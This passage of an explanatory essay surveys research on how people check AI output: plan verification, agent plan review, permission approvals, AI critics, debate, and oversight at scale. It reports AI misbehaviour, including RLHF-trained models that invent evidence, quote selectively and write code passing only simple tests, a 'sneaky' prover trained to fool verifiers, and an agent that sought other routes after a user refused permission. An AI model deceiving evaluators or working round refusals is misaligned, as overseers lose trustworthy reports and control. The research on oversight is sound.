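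Two days after the release, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further claims, but so far it proves none of them outright.

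## Plans and research proposals

A program can check some plans as reliably as proof-checking software checks a proof, because someone has written down every rule the plan has to obey. Other plans, such as a courier firm's plan to reorganise its vans and depots, depend on how people will behave or how experiments will turn out, so checkers have to test them as well as read them.

### Plans that a program can check

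Suppose a traveller asks an AI to plan a rail journey that arrives before noon. The AI proposes a train that reaches a junction at 10:42 and a connection that leaves at 10:45. The timetable requires at least five minutes to change trains there, so a program with access to the timetable can reject the itinerary immediately.

Classical planning, a branch of AI that dates from around 1970, describes every problem by the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which are the facts it changes. To check a plan, a program starts from the initial facts, confirms the preconditions of each step in turn and applies its effects, then tests whether the goal holds. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of steps. VAL, a program that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004,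 uses this method to check plans in PDDL, the standard language for such problems.

Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-hard for this kind of problem. That makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly. But this result describes the worst case. Journey planners find rail itineraries in a fraction of a second because timetables are a much easier special case.

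A plan can also be too long to check, even if each step is simple. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A computer can check the roughly one million moves for 20 discs in under a second. Checking the solution for 64 discs would take about 585 years at a billion moves per second.

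A plan that passes this kind of check follows the stated rules, but it can still fail in practice. A traveller can miss a connection because the first train is late. A traveller who needs to bring a bicycle but didn't mention it may get a valid itinerary on trains that don't carry bicycles.

### Plans that depend on the world

Suppose a doctor asks an AI for a plan to open a clinic in a small town. The AI proposes leasing an empty shop, hiring two nurses and reaching 30 patients a day within six months. Someone who has run a clinic can check whether the budget adds up, whether the plan leaves enough time to get a licence, and whether nurses in the area would work for the proposed salary.

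The plan also assumes 30 patients a day, a number that depends on how satisfied people are with their current doctors, what they hear from their neighbours and whether a competitor opens nearby. No document lists these facts, so no program can check the plan against them. An experienced manager can judge whether 30 is plausible, but two such managers may disagree, and neither can prove the other wrong until the clinic opens.

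Funders likewise have to choose between research proposals by reading them, before anyone knows how the experiments will turn out. Researchers have now tested how well people can judge proposals this way.

### Carrying out 43 research ideas

In the first stage of a two-stage test, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas written by 49 researchers with ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for example to make them more accurate or less biased. The researchers spent an average of 5.5 hours writing up each idea. The AI system produced 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. In some cases, one of the study's authors chose the best ideas instead of relying on the system's ranking.

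A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell who had written them. The 79 reviewers, nearly all of whom had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals, spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. They rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones.

There were already signs that these ratings were unreliable. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and measured how well one group's scores predicted whether the other would rank an idea near the top or the bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for finished papers at a leading AI conference. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85), but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

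In the second stage, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's. Participants chose topics they knew and each received a random idea within those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing which ideas came from an AI.

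| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores also fell significantly more. But the study is too small to establish that the AI's ideas were worse in the end, because the final differences could be due to chance when each idea is treated as one data point.

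The participants' changes to the ideas explain little of the drop. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups. In six of the AI's ideas, they replaced a costly evaluation by people with an automatic one, but when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

A better explanation, based on the reviewers' comments, is that before the experiments they often assumed a method would work and asked whether it would be exciting if it did. Afterwards they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, needed too much computing power or lacked a comparison with earlier methods. A careful reader could have caught some of these faults in the proposal. For example, one of the AI's ideas relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

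How the AI's ideas were selected probably contributed too. Choosing the proposals that look best on paper from a pool of 200 will tend to pick some that look better than they are. The human researchers each submitted one idea, which they rated on average as only slightly better than their typical one.

### How much a reading reveals

The reviews hardly predicted which ideas would do well, a problem the average scores don't show. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the AI's, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. For effectiveness, the correlations were 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for the AI's.

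With so few ideas, these correlations are very uncertain. By a standard calculation, the true correlation for overall scores could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6 for human ideas and from −0.5 to 0.3 for the AI's. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, which lowers the correlation even if the first readers judged the ideas well. Still, the results give no reason to think that an expert can pick out the better of two plausible ideas after half an hour's reading, though that may be enough to reject a hopeless one.

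Checking a proposal reliably, by carrying it out, takes far more work than reading it. A researcher needed 5.5 hours to write a proposal. Reading it took about a tenth as long, and carrying it out took about 19 times as long, so the checking ratio is far above 1. Each project cost about $2,700 in pay, plus computing and roughly $200 for the final reviews, while a review of the written idea cost $25. Several participants turned their projects into papers, so some of that money paid for more than checking.

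These were small projects about prompting. The AI model dates from 2024, and newer models may well have better ideas. But the reviewers also failed to predict which human ideas would succeed, so their difficulty doesn't depend on the model.

### Reviewing an agent's plan before it acts

AI agents often show the user a plan before they start work. A plan for a trip or a bank transfer is much shorter than a research proposal, and the user knows what they want, so the plan should be easier to review.

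*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a TV repair and planning a trip to Japan. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions, some could do both and some neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to give the right result.

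Averaged over the tasks, about 87% of participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones, and about the same share trusted the correct ones. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement.

These figures are somewhat unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan could still work. When the agent carried out the flawed plan for a credit card payment without help, it got the right result 78% of the time. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could do only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions. The tutorial had explained this rule, but at least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

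Editing the plan helped in the currency task, though only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it ended up with a correct result. For all three plans that were already correct, average quality fell after people edited them. In the simplest task, changing an alarm, the agent succeeded about 92% of the time with its own plan and about 78% of the time with plans that people could edit.

Even when the final plan was correct, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, about a third. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could step in while the agent worked got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current agents carry out plans much more reliably, but reviewing a plan still can't catch mistakes the agent makes later.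 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research finding that experienced developers still treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

Newer interfaces haven't solved the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a technology company an agent that browses the web. The employees could edit the agent's plan, watch it work, take over the browser and approve important actions. They completed 31 attempts at three tasks, and 16 ended with a wrong result. The worst results came from a task to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, where ten of 12 attempts went wrong.

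The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with another 12 people, participants found errors faster with it, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, though the test may have been too small to detect a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people who used the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

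Asking people to think harder doesn't reliably help either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and the drafts based on them. Some of the plans had wrong, missing or irrelevant steps. One prompt asked people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked what would happen if a key step changed. In a simple comparison, people who saw the assumptions prompt accepted flawed work least often, though the difference from people who saw no prompt could be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the same group was the least accurate, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the prompt helps.

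People can also miss errors when they check actively. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what an agent had produced, but often didn't look at the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely.

### Requests for permission

Many agents also ask for permission before individual actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. Each request takes only seconds to answer, but a long session can produce hundreds.

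Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they seem to read plans more carefully, but neither figure measures how well people check. If nearly all requests were safe, someone who read every one would also approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a sound plan because they now want something else.

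Planting an error gives better evidence. Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding a person like them would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own code, and Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or the automated check blocked safe commands. But a user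 at work would have to catch several times as many of the commands as the testers did to match the automated check.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval didn't contain enough information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user has to open the script to find out what it will do to their files.

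Users who approve every request may not trust the agent more than others do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent kept trying other ways to do the task, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

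### More hypotheses than tests

AI makes experiments easy to propose but often does much less to speed up running them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

A scientist with time to test five hypotheses can test better ones if they have 50 to choose from instead of only five, provided they can tell which are promising. The experiment with the 43 ideas suggests that identifying the promising ones is the hard part.

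Scientists still mostly decide for themselves which AI-generated hypotheses to test in the laboratory. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reports that experts made this decision for the hypotheses produced by Google's Co-Scientist, a system in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses.

In fields where experiments are fast, researchers can judge such choices by their results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for eight problems in AI research. An AI model proposed one experiment after another, and a separate coding agent ran them. The model could use up to 40 hours of computing on a high-end chip over at most five days. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coding agent under the same limits.

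Efficiency was measured by how much computing each attempt needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. Because attempts were judged by their results, no reviewer had to guess whether an experiment was a good idea.

This doesn't contradict the earlier study, in which the AI's ideas did poorly. Opus 5.5 is a much newer model, and it could learn from each experiment before it proposed the next. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave it the problem to solve, while the earlier AI system had to come up with its own project.

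Measuring results still took some human checking. An AI auditor looked for runs that had reached their score by breaking the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and people confirmed every case it flagged. The method also depends on problems with a numerical score and quick feedback, which Jaffe and Sherburn chose deliberately. It can't be used to compare 20 models on a biology experiment that takes a year.

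### Cheaper tests

People who can't afford to carry out a whole plan can test part of it. The doctor could rent a room two days a week for three months before signing a lease on the shop. This pilot would measure demand from real patients, which reading the plan can't do. But it may attract people who were already unhappy with their old doctor, and there may be few others like them. It also can't show whether the nurses will stay or how the clinic will run once the doctor is no longer there every day.

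A simulation takes even less time. Someone writes down assumptions, and a program calculates what would happen under the plan. This makes the clinic a problem like the rail itinerary. If each appointment takes 35 minutes, for example, two nurses who work eight hours each can see only 26 patients a day, so the plan for 30 fails. The doctor can't use the simulation to find out whether 30 patients will come, because that number is one of the assumptions.

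He and colleagues suggest running agents in simulation first, so that the user can look at the result as well as the plan. In their experiment, this could have revealed the unsuitable itinerary for Japan before the agent booked anything. It works only if the simulation is close enough to the real system.

The doctor can also commit in stages and stop if one goes badly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a theoretical model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, gives a reason to do this with long plans. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole plan has only a 37% chance. To have at least an 80% chance at each check that no step has failed since the last one, the doctor has to check at least every 22 steps.

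These checks help only if problems are visible by then. The doctor could get the licence, hire the nurses and repaint the shop on schedule without learning anything about demand. It is better to start with the stage that could make the plan fail, even if that stage achieves little in itself. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* similarly argues that some scientific simulations deserve priority because they settle much of the later work.

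Forecasts take the least human effort, because nobody has to carry out the plan. Si and colleagues propose training models on the results of past projects to predict which new ideas will work. An early experiment from the first stage of their study suggests some caution. Given pairs of conference papers rewritten as proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. When it ranked the study's new ideas, it matched the reviewers' ranking only 53.3% of the time. The tasks differ, and the reviewers' ranking was itself unreliable. But the conference papers were written by people who already knew their results, which may have made the good ones easier to recognise.

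Current models may forecast much better, but a user can find out only by comparing many forecasts with actual outcomes. For plans like the clinic, those outcomes can take years.

### Outcomes that come late or never

Better AI can speed up the thinking that goes into a plan, but it can't always shorten the wait for results. Liang notes that clinical trials would still take years even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds. It also takes time to build a clinic's reputation, to see the effects of a change in a school's teaching methods, and to get results from some research on keeping future AI systems safe. This wait is one reason such safety research is hard to check.

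Even when the outcome is known, it may be weak evidence of whether the plan was good. Suppose good clinic plans succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 40%, and the doctor's plan had a 50% chance of being good. That chance rises only to 64% if the clinic succeeds and falls to 33% if it fails. Judging a planner well therefore requires outcomes from many plans, but most people who open a clinic open only one.

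Rejected plans usually have no outcome. A bank that funds one proposed clinic in ten can count how many of those it funded fail, but it never learns how many of the other nine would have succeeded. If its loan officers wrongly distrust a certain kind of plan, they may never see the evidence that would correct them. The bank could learn more by funding a few rejected plans at random, but it would have to be willing to lose money on some of them.

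## Experiments in which AI helps people check

A person who can't read a whole program, or can't wait to see how a plan turns out, can ask another AI for help. In *assisted checking*, the AI criticises the work, debates it, searches for evidence or summarises it, and the person still makes the decision. This can let the person decide faster or with less expertise, or catch a larger share of the errors with the same time and expertise.

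### How the help works

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a function that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". The AI writes one that tests whether the file's path starts with those characters. A reviewer could read this several times and see nothing wrong. A second AI, acting as a critic, points out that files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass the test, and the reviewer can confirm this in seconds by trying it. The example is adapted from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

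In the search model, a good critic lowers *k*, the average time to find an error, because the reviewer no longer has to think of the flaw. This works only if the flaw takes less effort to confirm than to find. A comment that a function "may be insecure" leaves the reviewer searching as before. False comments also take time, since the reviewer must investigate each one before dismissing it.

Debate is meant to help when the reviewer can't tell whether the critic is right. Two AIs defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If one AI claims that a character dies halfway through a novel, the other can quote a later scene in which the character is alive, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole novel.

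Decomposition means splitting a task into parts that a person can judge separately, as fact-checkers do when they break a biography into single claims. Irving and colleagues' original proposal combines this with debate, so that the judge has to settle only one small part of the dispute. For example, if an AI disputes a 1,000-step argument and in each round names the half of the remaining steps that contains the error, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, and the judge doesn't have to read the rest. But the AI has to be able to locate the error. The method also fails if every step is sound and the fault is an omission.

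### Critics for summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest kind of help. OpenAI's contractors read summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long and listed every fault they could find. Some contractors also saw eight comments from an AI critic, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. An AI wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including some with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot.

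Contractors with the critic found 45% of the deliberate flaws, and those without it found 27%. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the critic didn't make contractors noticeably less careful about what they reported. Most of the additional criticisms were minor, but the contractors also found more serious faults.

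An earlier trial shows what happened to checking time.

| Help | Time per summary | Criticisms per summary | Time per criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 minutes | 0.74 | 8.5 minutes |
| Four AI comments | 5.82 minutes | 1.06 | 5.5 minutes |
| Eight AI comments | 6.26 minutes | 1.31 | 4.8 minutes |

The contractors found more flaws with the AI's help but saved little or no time per summary, partly because Saunders and colleagues had asked them to be thorough. If the search model applies, a rise in detection from 27% to 45% in the same time means that *k* fell by almost half. A checker content to find 27% of the flaws could then stop in about half the time, but the experiment didn't test this.

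Some other results were less encouraging. When people had to pick the better of two summaries, human-written comments improved their accuracy, but the gain from AI comments was small enough to be due to chance. Adding quotations to the AI's comments saved nearly a minute per summary, but highlighting the words that a comment shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could detect some flawed summaries but not explain what was wrong with them. A warning without an explanation doesn't give a person a specific flaw to check.

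Critics have since been used on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference produced AI reviews for all 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey for the paper, authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, among other things. The survey measured opinions of the reviews. To learn whether human reviewers catch more errors with them, a conference could plant errors in papers, as medical editors did, and show the AI review to only half of the reviewers.

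### CriticGPT and computer code

McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

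CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code. The contractors who inserted the bugs were asked to choose ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries, so the test was, if anything, biased against the AI. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software library.

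The critic also raised false alarms. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more invented ones and more trivial complaints. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which suits a bank's payment system better than a throwaway script.

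Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, but reported fewer invented ones. The AI therefore did most of the detecting, and the contractors mostly filtered out false alarms. Their filtering is useful if a false alarm would waste another engineer's afternoon, but matters less if an automated test can dismiss false alarms without human effort.

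GPT-4 is now old, and a current critic would probably catch more errors. McAleese and colleagues also acknowledge that the contractors were not the best available reviewers.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people to stand in for future AI systems. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words that only the debaters had read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could quote short passages, which software marked as genuine.

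For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser, who had been assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to one adviser. The debates were also about a third shorter than the conversations with one adviser.

The difference between debate and a single adviser came largely from evidence that a dishonest adviser could leave out. In 52% of the mistakes made with a single adviser, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and can supply that evidence. Judges still made avoidable mistakes in debates. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after one round, before either side could answer the other.

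Debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so an opponent had less deception to expose. As a dishonest adviser, it fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for people.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

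| Experiment | Who argued | Judge's accuracy with one adviser | Judge's accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements in just over 1,000 hours, an average of about nine minutes each across debates and the other conditions. Reading one of the stories would take roughly 20 minutes. People who read such stories without a time limit answer about 89% of these hard questions correctly, so debate brought judges close to that accuracy in perhaps half the time. The saving disappears if someone has several questions about the same story, because they need to read it only once.

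Combining the verdicts of up to six judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. But six judgements at nine minutes each take nearly an hour, longer than one person would need to read the story twice.

### Debates with a current model

The bottom row of the table comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They recruited 507 people online and asked them about scientific and technical developments that few non-specialists know about, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In the debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

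People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike a single adviser, helps people correct their beliefs.

The result is weaker than it sounds. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the margin of error on a final score is about ten points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two final scores could also be due to chance.

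These judges probably did so much worse than Khan's partly because they could verify less of what they were told. Khan's debaters could quote from the story, and software checked every quotation. In a survey of Khan's judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warned that without such a check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Khan's judges were also trained and selected, while Carro's were ordinary members of an online panel, so the two experiments can't separate these explanations.

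Pooling judgements helped again. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' individual verdicts by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Having the judges discuss the question did not improve accuracy further.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges given the profiles of such people reached 78.5%, which suggests that a developer could save human time by replacing human judges with AI. Carro's results are a reason for caution. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

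Other debate research provides little evidence about human effort. Debate beat a single adviser on every type of task, including mathematics and code, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), but the judges were all language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate mainly to produce training signals for AI.

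### Splitting work into parts

Most of the evidence on decomposition comes from the studies of images and prose described earlier. Those studies suggest that decomposition makes people's verdicts more consistent but doesn't make checking faster.

Splitting the work can still save expert time if people with less training can judge the parts, but someone has to check that the parts work together as a whole. For instance, each line of a courier firm's weekly plan might be feasible on its own, while two lines need the same van at the same hour.

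### When an AI learns to win approval

Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems like the ones in these experiments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI is trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss certain kinds of errors, the AI can learn to make them.

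Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training an AI on human feedback can teach it to mislead people when nobody intends it to. For reading comprehension, 35 people had three minutes to judge an AI's answer and its argument, and could consult a passage of several thousand words. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run tests. The researchers compared how often people accepted wrong answers before and after that training.

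| Task and source of training signal | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the evaluators didn't try less hard. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained AI's work (558 seconds, up from 540).

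The increase was larger for reading in percentage points, but about the same for both tasks in relative terms. Being able to run the code seems to have protected the programmers at first, but training still weakened that protection. The data can't show why the increases differ, because the two tasks also used different AI models, evaluators, time limits and training signals.

The evaluators' comments help explain how each group was misled. Three minutes is too short to read the whole passage, so readers had to rely on the AI's account. After training, the AI invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively and contradicted itself less. The programmers mostly wrote a few simple tests, and the trained AI's programs often passed them. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained AI's program for the same problem passed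 58% of the full set. The trained AI's wrong programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on their tests.

For programming, Wen and colleagues trained the AI using a stand-in for human approval. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that evaluators checked programs in much this way. As expected, the AI learned to pass simple tests, which makes the result relevant to companies that accept code because it passes a few tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the AI misled people far less often.

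The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism could still affect an AI critic, which can learn to make comments that sound right. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by planting bugs, so that the people rating CriticGPT's comments knew of at least one real fault. Khan's quotation checker would similarly expose invented evidence, but not a genuine quotation taken out of context.

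### Training an AI to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train an AI to write solutions that people can verify. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Training rewards a "helpful" AI for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" AI for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. With each round of training, the verifier learns from more convincing wrong solutions.

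The researchers then had people check solutions under a time limit. As the AIs' training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful AI's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky AI's.

Unlike Wen's AI, the helpful AI was rewarded for approval only if its solution was also correct. This kind of training therefore needs problems with known answers, and whether the clearer style carries over to problems without them is a separate question. The sneaky AI's success is a further reason not to treat clear writing as evidence of correctness. A person can check a clear solution more quickly if its author was trying to be right, but may be easier to fool if the author wasn't.

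### Checking after a machine has checked

People often receive work that an automated checker has already approved. It makes sense for them to spend less time checking it, as it does when an AI's drafts improve.

The danger is that people stop checking altogether. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and a machine removes four fifths of them. If nobody checks further, 2% of drafts go out with an error. That is more than twice as many as in the earlier example with *k* at 5 minutes, where a careful person checked without a machine. The remaining errors may also be harder to find, since the machine has probably removed the obvious ones.

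Some indirect evidence suggests that people do less of their own searching when AI helps them. In Saunders's experiment, contractors with help recorded about 50% more criticisms in total than those without, but took so many from the AI that they must have written only about half as many themselves. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments often kept or deleted them and less often added new ones. This doesn't prove that they looked less carefully, because the AI may already have made the points they would have made. In Saunders's experiment, contractors with help also spent as long on each summary as those without.

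Approvals without a comment also became more common at the software company that relied heavily on automated reviewers, but its human reviewers had more changes to handle too. A direct test would give two groups the same drafts with the same planted errors and tell only one group that a machine had approved them.

Some organisations do not rely on a person reading everything. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe an AI coaching tool that held more than 350,000 conversations with people between therapy sessions. Citing research on how well people stay alert, they argue that having clinicians review every output fails at scale and may make the tool less safe. They combine preventive design and automated monitoring with continuing evaluation by clinicians. Several of them work for the company that runs the tool.

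A person working with an AI doesn't always check better than the AI alone. In Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. But *READY or Not* (2026) cites later studies in which human-AI teams didn't reliably beat their stronger member, and warns that mandatory human review can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking.

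### Which outputs people have tested

The experiments with human judges cover only summaries, questions about short stories, factual claims and short programs. Researchers chose these tasks partly because they already knew the right answers or could plant errors. Real projects produce far more output than any of these judges had to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, and no known research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI-written code and experiments.

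The most striking evidence on written proofs is a single case, in which readers using AI found serious faults in Masullo's 940-page draft within hours. AI critics suit this work because a mathematician can often confirm an error much faster than they could find it. They should also suit office documents when the fault is a wrong total or a figure that doesn't match its source, but the timings of professionals who used AI for such documents don't measure this benefit separately.

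For images, the comparable help has mostly been a reference picture, such as the real X-rays that helped radiologists pick out synthetic ones.

Hardly any experiments have tested whether AI helps people check plans. The closest ones gave people prompts to think harder or a display of an agent's assumptions, and neither reliably improved their judgments. An AI critic could tell the doctor with the clinic plan that the plan leaves no time to get a licence, and the doctor could confirm that by looking up the rules. But if the critic says that only 15 patients a day will come instead of 30, the doctor has no quotation to look up and no test to run.

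## Whether checking stays affordable as AI improves

AI systems produce more work every year, but the number of people able to check it grows slowly. People can keep up only if each piece of work takes less effort to check, or if they can safely leave more of it unchecked. Their ability to keep up depends partly on whether checking work is generally easier than doing it.

### Checking compared with doing

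Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He thought this also held for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If he is right, people can supervise an AI that does a job better than they could, much as a restaurant critic can judge a dish without being able to cook it.

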